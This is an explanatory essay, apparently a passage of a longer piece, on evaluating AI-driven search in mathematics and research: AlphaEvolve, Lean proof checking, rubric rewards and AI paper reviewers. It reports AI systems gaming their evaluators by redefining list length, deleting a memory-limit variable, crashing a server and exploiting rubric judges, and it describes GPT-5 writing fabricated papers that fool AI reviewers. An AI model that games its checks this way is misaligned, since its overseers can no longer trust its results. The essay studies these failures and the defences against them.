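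The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve often saw it exploit flaws in their evaluators. One told Bäuerle and colleagues that the system had created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant, which would mislead any evaluator that relied on the length. Another said that when they had thought it was doing well, it was often cheating. Over three months, the eleven mathematicians set up more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each. They typically started with a short run, looked at what it produced, corrected the setup and tried again before committing to a run of several days.

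Users also had to make the scores informative. One mathematician wanted to slice all the edges of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. The number of cuts alone didn't show whether AlphaEvolve was getting closer to a solution with one fewer. The mathematician suggested partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that a solution that slices 99% of them may look very different from one that slices them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team proposed a heavy penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions but complete ones would still score better.

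Some high scores are just luck. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The search tried about 2,500 designs and closed about half of the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible probe.

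A probe's error also depended on the random numbers used at the start of its training, so a mediocre design could score well by chance. Kramár and colleagues believe that chance explains a large early improvement in their run. They made the evaluator train each design several times with different random numbers, and they advise other users to track measures that the search isn't optimising. In a separate project, their score counted a missing reply as a success, and AlphaEvolve sometimes found ways to crash the server.

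Cheating can become more common when the model that proposes changes has more understanding. Ishibashi and colleagues ran Vesper with two models from OpenAI. According to another model that inspected the programs, between 8% and 17% of the stronger model's programs exploited the evaluator, compared with none of the weaker model's. A capable model can read the evaluation code and work out what the code fails to check.

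### Three ways to catch it

AlphaEvolve's developers had already seen many of these tricks, so they listed them in a prompt for a language model that criticises the evaluator before the run starts. A user also tries the evaluator on a few candidates in a test stage. Bäuerle and colleagues report that users found the criticism helpful, but that cheating still often emerged during runs. They describe the evidence that their tools are effective as limited.

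Limiting what the model may edit prevents some tricks entirely. In one problem Cheng and colleagues studied, the program had to place language models on chips with limited memory. When the model writing the program could rewrite the whole file, it deleted the variable that held the memory limit, then handled the resulting error so that the program kept running. Restricting its edits to a marked section of the code kept the limit in place.

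Restricting the search to small edits can rule out good ideas that require a new structure. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites when the search needs more variety. Small edits would probably not have stopped the load balancer from ignoring 97% of the experts, since its function was to determine how the experts were treated.

Vesper uses a second language model to inspect each program after it has been scored. If this model classifies the program as exploiting the evaluator instead of solving the problem, the program can't become a parent. The model is given the code as well as the score, so it may detect exploits that a formula would miss.

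The circle problem was not a hard test of this remedy, because impossible scores were easy to rule out. Without the inspector, the highest scores from the stronger model exceeded ten billion. Yet even if 26 equal circles could fill the whole square, their radii would add up to only √(26/π), or about 2.88. The researchers could therefore reject every score above 3. With this rule they got a best valid total of 2.63599, and no setting with the inspector did better. Ishibashi and colleagues nevertheless say that the inspector improved the search with the stronger model. The inspector may be more useful for problems where nobody knows which scores are impossible, but the experiment didn't test that.

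### Replacing intelligibility with a count

AlphaEvolve's users usually want something that a program can measure, such as speed or the size of a circle. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues also wanted programs that people could understand when they used AlphaEvolve to explain how humans, monkeys, rats and fruit flies learn from rewards (*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, preprint, May 2026). Each candidate was a short program that predicted a subject's next choice from its earlier choices and rewards. Accuracy is easy to score, but a prediction is of little use to a psychologist who can't tell how the program made it.

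Intelligibility is a hard-to-formalise criterion, so they used a proxy called Halstead effort. It estimates how much work a programmer would need to understand a program by counting its operators (such as + and =) and its operands (the variables and numbers they act on):

volume = (total operators + total operands) × log₂(distinct operators + distinct operands)

difficulty = (distinct operators ÷ 2) × (total operands ÷ distinct operands)

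effort = volume × difficulty

For example, here are two rules that a program might use to update how much it values an option after a reward:

```
value = value + rate * (reward - value)
value = reward
```

The first moves the value part of the way towards the latest reward. It has five operators, counting the pair of brackets as one, and five operands, three of them distinct. Its volume is 10 × log₂ 8 = 30, its difficulty is about 4.2, and its effort is 125. The second replaces the old value with the latest reward, and its effort is about 2.4.

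The formula doesn't depend on variable names. Renaming "reward" to "x7" throughout would make the program harder to read but wouldn't change its calculated effort.

AlphaEvolve first searched for accuracy alone. The best programs predicted choices about as well as neural networks did, but they were long and repetitive, with nearly 13 times the Halstead effort of models that scientists had written by hand. Then it searched for programs with less effort, and the evaluator rejected any whose accuracy fell below a minimum. (Without a minimum, an almost empty program would win.) The researchers set the minimum at three levels, measured by how much of the accuracy gained over the handwritten model a program had to keep:

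| Gain in accuracy that a program had to keep | Effort compared with the most accurate program | How readable the researchers found it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | easy to understand |
| 75% | 14% | fully understandable with moderate effort |
| 90% | 30% | often not fully understandable |

The programs in the top row had about 59% of the effort of the handwritten models, and nearly all the evolved programs predicted choices better than those models. Kasenberg and colleagues judged that the proxy worked well, but they didn't report a test with independent readers.

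Another language model still had to rewrite the simplified programs with better comments and organisation, and an automatic check compared outputs to make sure the programs behaved the same way. The researchers also combined the main ideas for each group of subjects into a single program by hand.

The researchers could misread even a readable program. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose among four options and received between 1 and 100 points. On first reading the evolved programs, the researchers thought the chosen option's value moved gradually towards each new reward, as in the first rule above. Automatic tests that removed parts of the programs showed that the second rule was enough. This led to the surprising prediction that a high reward on the last turn should make people repeat their choice, but high rewards on earlier turns should make them switch. The researchers went back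 to the data and found this pattern.

The proxy may have worked partly because a language model wrote the candidates. The model had learned from code that people wrote for each other, and it used familiar names such as "learning rate" without being rewarded for it. A blind search for low Halstead effort would not have favored names that mean something to a psychologist.

Neither a program's accuracy nor its simplicity shows whether a brain works the same way. Kasenberg and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses that scientists have to test with new experiments, for example by looking for brain activity that matches a variable in the program.

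## Mathematical proofs judged by a proof checker

A program can check a mathematical proof without understanding it, however long or ingenious the proof is. Such a program is one of the best evaluators there is, which contradicts the broadest form of the argument about complex candidates. People still have to make sure that the theorem is the one they meant to prove and decide whether it is worth proving.

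### Three lines of Lean

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics in a language precise enough for a computer to check. All the examples here use one called Lean. This is a Lean proof that two even numbers add up to an even number:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b k m : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * k) (hb : b = 2 * m) :
    a + b = 2 * (k + m) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines state the theorem that if a is twice k and b is twice m, then a + b is twice (k + m). The last line is the proof. It replaces a with 2k and b with 2m, then multiplies out the bracket. Both sides become 2k + 2m, so Lean accepts the proof.

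Lean expands those instructions into a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. The kernel only matches symbols, so it checks a proof about twelve-dimensional geometry the same way. A proof it accepts covers every pair of even numbers, whereas a test suite could try a billion pairs and miss one that fails.

A program could cheat by using the word "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof, or by redefining something that the theorem relies on. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's open collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, therefore rejects any proof that uses "sorry" or non-standard axioms, and uses separate tools to look for tampering. It also mentions a bug in the kernel that has since been fixed. Programmers can fix weaknesses like these without knowing anything about the theorem.

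### AlphaProof's reward

Lean's verdict on a proof can serve as a simple reward for reinforcement learning. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes several proofs of the same statement, and Lean's verdict on each one sets its reward. Lean rejects a wrong proof even if it would persuade a tired reader.

DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from a proof checker's verdicts. It needed many problems stated in Lean, and translating them by hand is slow. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), its designers automated the translation and trained it on about 80 million problems. Translation errors probably do little harm during training, because a mistranslated problem is still something to prove or disprove.

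A hard problem gives no reward until the system solves it. For the same reason, Avida's programs did not evolve EQU when nothing else earned a reward. AlphaProof addressed this by training for some time on only the hard problem and variants of it. Any easier variants can act as stepping stones.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof and a geometry system called AlphaGeometry 2 together reached silver-medal standard. Other systems reached gold a year later. *Formal Conjectures* reports a test of a slightly updated AlphaProof, without the extra training on each problem, on 100 statements ranging from simple checks to solved research problems. This version proved 43% of them with 1,000 simulated search steps per problem and 49% with 16,000.

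Language models benefit a lot from being able to consult the checker as they work. GPT-5.6 Luna proved 26.5% of the same statements when it had to answer in one go, and 62% when it could run Lean and correct its mistakes. (The second figure comes from a single run, and the model could use other tools too.)

AlphaProof Nexus, a later system, combines a language model, AlphaProof and evolutionary selection among partly finished proofs. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's best version solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

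### Mistakes that readers missed

Lean can be stricter than readers who understand the subject. For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a proof and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, translated it into Lean, which accepted it. The human authors later noticed that a key step in ChatGPT's draft was wrong, which confused them until they translated the Lean version back into ordinary mathematics and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked.

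Other AI systems can also miss such gaps. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) went through several AI reviews before its author asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write the whole paper in Lean. On the second day of an eight-day run, the Lean work exposed gaps in two of the arguments that none of the reviews had found. The model then repaired them.

### Proving the wrong statement

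The proof checker Lean determines whether a proof establishes the formal statement. If that statement differs from what the mathematician intended, Lean will still accept a correct proof of it. Alexeev and Mixon encountered this problem when they disproved one of Erdős's conjectures in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets* (2025). The existing Lean version of the conjecture was wrong because it accidentally allowed a certain number to be zero. ChatGPT wrote their whole Lean proof, but they checked the statement themselves.

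The slips can be tiny. One definition in *Formal Conjectures* was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + x + 5. But it also required odd coefficients for every power above the polynomial's highest, which in this example means x³, x⁴ and so on. Those coefficients are always zero, and zero is even, so no polynomial qualified.

AlphaProof exposed a subtler mistake in Erdős problem 918. The problem concerns infinite graphs, which are infinite sets of points with links between some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give every two linked points different colours. Infinite sets come in different sizes. The set of whole numbers has size ℵ₀, and the next two sizes up are ℵ₁ and ℵ₂.

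Erdős and András Hajnal asked whether a graph with ℵ₂ points can need ℵ₂ colours even though any ℵ₁ of its points, taken with the links between them, need *at most* ℵ₀. A later paper by Erdős left out "at most". So did an internal draft of the Lean statement, which therefore required *exactly* ℵ₀. AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the draft. A short argument is enough to settle it:

1. Suppose such a graph exists, and take any ℵ₁ of its points. By assumption, ℵ₀ colours are enough for them.
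2. There are so many more points than colours that at least one colour must cover ℵ₁ points.
3. No two points of that colour are linked, so on their own they need only one colour.
4. But they are also a set of ℵ₁ points, so the draft says they need exactly ℵ₀ colours. This is a contradiction, so no such graph exists.

Every step is valid, so Lean accepts the proof. If "at most" is restored, step 4 fails because one colour is allowed, and the proof does not solve the real problem. A mathematician would probably be suspicious of a four-line solution to a research problem.

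In Erdős problem 728, the published wording itself was at fault. For any positive numbers ε and C, it asked for whole numbers a, b and n such that

- a and b are both greater than εn
- a + b is greater than n + C log n
- a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!

The notation 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Suppose ε is 2 and C is 1,000. Then n = 1, a = 3 and b = 4 work. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so C has no effect, and 3! × 4! = 144 divides 1! × 6! = 720. A similar choice with n = 1 works for every ε and C. The corrected version also puts an upper limit on a + b, which rules out these choices.

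*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle on 4 January 2026, but the problem's wording was still vague and nobody was sure what Erdős had intended. Two days later Aristotle produced another proof, based on an answer from GPT-5.2 Pro, and the problem now counts as solved.

Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 unfaithful statements so far. Of these, 252 were the translator's mistakes, 16 came from errors in the published source, and 23 left out conventions that an expert would take for granted. Running provers on the collection is a good way to find such errors, since a suspiciously easy proof is often a sign of one.

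People still have to compare the statement with what its author meant. Every contribution needs a human reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics, and any claimed solution to an open problem is reviewed again. Checking the statements is far less work than reading the proofs, because even a very long proof may have a statement of only a few lines. It also helps if somebody else wrote the statement before the search for a proof began. When OpenAI announced a solution to part of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, its Lean proof used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, with only minor technical changes.

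This check is easy to skip when there are hundreds of statements. An AI system translated the 492 sequence conjectures into Lean. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026) reported that a later project's claimed disproof of one of them was certainly false, because it had confused two sequences. Tom Adamczewski, who had used the translations without checking them further, agreed that people should check such claims by hand. The 44 proofs that Tsoukalas and colleagues reported use the same translations, so some may not settle the original conjectures.

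### Whether the theorem is worth having

In November 2025 Aristotle proved Erdős problem 124, which had been open for about thirty years. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, was unimpressed. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, he says the proof is correct but about as hard as a competition problem. Erdős had asked two versions of the question, and Aristotle solved the easier one. Bloom doubts that anyone had thought about it seriously, and he himself had put it on his website and moved on.

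Another participant regretted the lack of a more automated way to determine a result's value. The benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) later relied on Bloom's own judgement for this. He chose open problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it, and he reviewed the machine-translated statements for accuracy. Epoch AI reports his estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

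### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough.

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts have a Lean proof, according to repository figures in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and admits that some results without Lean proofs may be flawed. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes a company representative as saying that about half of the results were released without full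 verification. OpenAI had been more careful in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, when it helped formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

Within about a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also affected the other two. It revised 14 more. OpenAI says it found these problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the revisions changed statements, hypotheses and citations as well as proofs. The proof checker Lean would reject a step with the wrong sign, but it can't check whether a hypothesis is the one people care about or whether a paper credits earlier work.

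Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results that Lean hasn't checked. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the manuscripts he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

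A correct proof may still be of little use to mathematicians if they can't follow it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He said that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. He was judging the result's importance, which is separate from whether the proof is correct.

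Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect the model poses its own problems. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine about this. If the mathematicians are right, perhaps no one considered whether some of these questions were worth asking until the model had answered them.

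### When the answer key is wrong

Many mathematics benchmarks, including Epoch AI's FrontierMath, ignore the proof and compare only the final answer with an answer key. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid, and had people review them before changing anything. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). A breakdown on systems-analysis.ru lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 147 of the original 350.

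Experts who surely understood mathematics wrote the FrontierMath problems, but each problem was hard enough that even they could easily make a mistake. A grader using a wrong answer key will mark a correct answer wrong with no sign of the error, whereas a faulty proof in Lean fails at a particular step that somebody can inspect.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that all the models' scores rose after the correction, while their rankings stayed broadly similar. The faulty problems had presumably lowered every model's score, so someone who only wanted to know which model was best would have had little reason to suspect the answer key.

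## Machine-written research judged by rubrics and AI reviewers

A proof checker can confirm a theorem, but most machine learning research consists of experiments, and no program can confirm that they were the right ones to run. A good paper asks a question worth answering, tests it fairly and draws conclusions that the results support. This kind of quality, like musical quality, is hard to formalise. People have tried to evaluate machine-written research by splitting quality into hundreds of small criteria, using language models as reviewers, and asking experts.

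### A tree of 8,316 points

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether AI agents can repeat published research. It uses 20 papers from the 2024 meeting of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. An agent receives a paper and has to write the code for its experiments from scratch, without looking at the original code. A fresh computer then runs the agent's code, so that graders can tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

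Each paper has a rubric, a written list of specific points for grading an attempt. The points form a tree. A grader marks only the smallest points, as pass or fail, and every larger item gets the weighted average of the items below it. Here is a tiny invented example:

```
paper replicated                                62.5%
  new method works as reported (weight 3)         50%
    code for the method is correct (1)            pass
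    training runs to the end (1)                  pass
    accuracy matches the paper's (2)              fail
  old method tested for comparison (weight 1)    100%
    code for the method is correct (1)            pass
    accuracy matches the paper's (1)              pass
```

Matching results would be enough to show that an agent had replicated the paper. The points for correct code and completed runs serve as partial credit, like the rewards for simpler logic functions in Avida.

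Starace and colleagues spent several weeks on each paper's rubric, writing it with one of the paper's authors. They kept splitting points until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 points, or about 416 per paper. The team found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of this quality.

Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so the researchers used a large language model (LLM) as the judge. To test it, they graded attempts at five papers themselves. A judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with them on 83% of the rubric points on average, compared with 48% for random marking. Its F1 score, which accounts for both undeserved passes and missed ones, was also 0.83. It cost about $66 per paper.

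About one mark in six was therefore wrong. Over hundreds of points, mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the total may be more reliable than the individual marks. This cancelling would not help if an agent learned which mistakes the judge makes. Starace and colleagues leave for future work any tests with submissions designed to fool the judge, and they say the judge is less accurate than an expert.

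The best agent in the main test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while people who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts. These models are very old now, but the grading method is still instructive.

Rubrics can be this detailed because the research already exists. The people who wrote them knew what the experiments should show, so the evaluator contains the answer, as Weasel's does. Nobody could write such a rubric for an experiment whose result is unknown.

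### Rubrics as a training reward

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In the version that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses, an LLM judge decides whether an answer meets each point, and the reward is

reward = (total weight of the points met) / (total weight of all the points)

If a rubric has three points with weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last scores 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) notes that an ordinary test is a rubric with only one point, such as whether the final answer is right. With more points, the method can cover tasks that have no single right answer. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) applies it to research plans. One of its prompts can include the rubric and instructs the model to address every point without mentioning the points directly.

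Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model on medical and science questions and checked the training judge's marks against three stronger models from different companies. Every 25 training steps, they took the points that the training judge had just started to award and measured what share of them all three stronger models rejected:

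| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Before training, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly awarded only about 10% of the medical points. Training then moved the model towards answers that the judge overrated, so the judge's mistakes made up a much larger share of the new points. Its most common mistake was to award a two-part point to an answer that covered only one part.

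The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes, but it couldn't make up for gaps in the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong models to compare answers from the trained model and the original. The judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubrics, but the original when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, relevant and concise.

A rubric for a question about headaches might give points for mentioning dehydration, eyestrain, high blood pressure and when to see a doctor. An answer that mentions all four and also recommends a dangerous dose of painkillers would get full marks, unless somebody thought to include a point about doses. The jazz players evolved under textbook rules had a similar problem.

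The judges without rubrics were language models too, so their preference is weaker evidence than a panel of doctors would provide. The study also used answers to questions, not research papers. But a research paper has at least as much room to cover every item on a rubric without being good, and I know of no reason why a longer text would be harder to pad.

Some researchers try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Rubric Dropout leaves out random points at each step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This makes it harder for the model to learn the quirks of a particular rubric, but it can't add points that the original rubric lacks.

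### Sakana's automated reviewer

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, proposes research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. It tries many versions of an experiment and builds on the ones that a language model rates most promising, so the model's judgment helps direct the search before there is a paper to review.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, also built an Automated Reviewer for the finished papers. OpenAI's o4-mini reads a paper along with the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. It writes five independent reviews, each of which lists strengths and weaknesses, scores qualities such as soundness and presentation, and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. The model then acts as a senior reviewer, reading all five reviews and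 making the final decision.

To test the reviewer, they compared its decisions with those of ICLR, a conference that publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. For a human comparison they used an experiment from 2021, in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers:

| | One human committee against another | Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 |
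| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Share of rejected papers it accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The 2025 papers are the fairer test because o4-mini may have seen the earlier decisions during training. The claim that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people is based mainly on balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on papers the conference accepted and papers it rejected. Its plain accuracy is lower than the human committee's, and on the older papers a reviewer that rejected everything would also have scored 65%.

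The Automated Reviewer also errs more often by accepting too many papers, and the human committee by rejecting too many. Out of 1,000 papers, a conference with an acceptance rate of 32%, close to ICLR's in 2025, would accept 320. At the error rates for 2025, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 266 of those 320 and 354 of the other 680, while the human committee would accept about 154 and 116. More than half of the papers the Automated Reviewer accepted would be ones the conference had rejected. That may be acceptable in a reviewer that gives advice, but it is a serious weakness in one that has to filter the output of a machine that can write papers continuously.

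Earlier versions had other problems. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reported 70% accuracy for its GPT-4o-based reviewer. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) tested the system's reviewer on ten papers written by people. The reviewer rejected nine, including at least four of the five that human reviewers had accepted. Ten papers are too few to measure an error rate, but this reviewer was clearly not too lenient.

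Human reviewers have judged some of the system's papers too. Yamada and colleagues picked the most promising outputs at each stage and submitted three papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop, where reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper averaged 6.33, where 6 means a weak accept. The team withdrew it, as planned from the start, but the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it otherwise. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, and the team thought none of its papers was good enough for the main conference.

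### Papers about experiments that never happened

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested AI reviewers on deliberately dishonest papers. GPT-5 wrote the papers, inventing results for experiments that nobody had run. Three OpenAI models reviewed them, and Jiang and colleagues used real ICLR submissions to set the pass marks.

The reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on the kind of deception, when the pass mark was set to match ICLR's acceptance rate of about 32%. At a slightly lower pass mark, they accepted up to 82%.

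Depending on the kind of deception, at least one of the three reviewers raised integrity concerns about 31% to 52% of these papers. Yet a reviewer that raised such a concern often gave the paper a passing score anyway. When Jiang and colleagues told the reviewers to check explicitly for fabrication, the reviewers raised concerns about 86% of papers instead of 57%, but they also accepted 44% instead of 28%. One fix the researchers recommend is to block any paper with an integrity warning unless a senior reviewer overrides the warning.

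No human reviewers took part, so the study doesn't show that people would have done better. A person who sees only the text can't tell for certain whether an experiment took place. The AI reviewers are old models, and they couldn't run code. But the system that wrote the papers got no feedback from the reviewers. A search that bred papers for high review scores would have had many more chances to find what the reviewers overrate.

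AI reviewers seem better at finding faults than at judging how much those faults matter. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. AI reviewers raised significant problems more often than each paper's best human reviewer, but more of their criticisms were wrong. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at a large AI conference, AAAI-26, where AI reviews cost less than $1 per paper. In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and reviewers preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy.

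An automatic system that revises papers to get better reviews may act on a mistaken criticism that a human author could ignore. *AppliedScientist* (2026), which studies such a system, warns that a better AI scientist won't make the process reliable if the reviewer keeps rewarding the wrong changes.

### How often human reviewers disagree

Scoring an AI reviewer against conference decisions treats those decisions as correct. NeurIPS has tested how reliable its decisions are. In 2014, its organisers sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *APRES* (2026) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 25.9% of those papers. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23.0%, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

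These figures are worse than they sound, because two committees that each reject most submissions will agree on many of them by chance. If each committee had accepted papers at random at the 2021 experiment's acceptance rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of the papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The real committees disagreed only about a third less often.

If the two committees accepted equal numbers of papers, the disagreements would split evenly, with each committee accepting 11.5% of all papers against the other's judgement. That is half of everything it accepted. A paper that got into the conference had roughly an even chance of getting in again. (Agreement on 77% of papers is slightly higher than the 73% in Yamada and colleagues' comparison, though both figures come from the 2021 experiment.)

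Noise on this scale doesn't seem limited to two years of one conference. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated it from ICLR reviews between 2017 and 2025, and a simulation of two committees with three reviewers per paper came very close to the 2021 result.

APRES ran a similar test on AI reviewers and found them highly consistent, especially when the models came from the same family. This consistency is useful to authors who want a predictable process, but it is weak evidence that the reviews are right, since related models may share the same mistakes. Human reviewers are more likely to make different mistakes from one another.

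Human-level understanding doesn't guarantee a dependable verdict. Conference reviewers usually have only a few hours for a paper, and it may be outside their specialty. Someone who has worked on the paper's question for months ought to judge it better.

### Two research questions from unpublished papers

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recruited judges of this kind from two research teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but had not yet made them public. Each team wrote down its paper's central question without hinting at a promising approach, and an AI agent tried to answer it. The team then graded the agent's paper as it would a conference submission.

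One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables starts receiving a different kind of data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit for running experiments.

The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. People stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts.

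The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. David Africa, who co-wrote the personas paper, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand", and thought the results came from choices made after the fact. Viet Nguyen, from the other team, said the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and then concluded that no such signal could work. He called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both found the writing dense and couldn't easily tell what mattered.

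The agents started with sensible ideas, quite close to the authors' own. They gave up on the ambitious ones after small tests, mostly on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents repeatedly asked their own AI reviewer for feedback, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. Its reviews contained many of the criticisms that the authors later made, but mixed them with many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again. The reviewer was also too generous, usually giving a weak reject to work that the authors thought was far below the standard. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewer could recognise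 good research or would have rejected any paper.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. But the disagreement between NeurIPS committees does little to explain scores this low, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some, including Claude Opus 5.

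### Ten alignment failures with a score

The same model did much better when it could measure its success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They invented training methods that each took about 30 minutes to run, and saw how each one scored.

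Every problem had three to five benchmarks. On each, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

It then took the geometric mean of the three fractions (the cube root of their product). A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps would have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall, so an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easy ones. The evaluator also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

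The agents reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to another benchmark that the agents didn't know about, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the researchers had the agents optimise a single benchmark instead, the result did not carry over, so the transfer depended on the variety of benchmarks.

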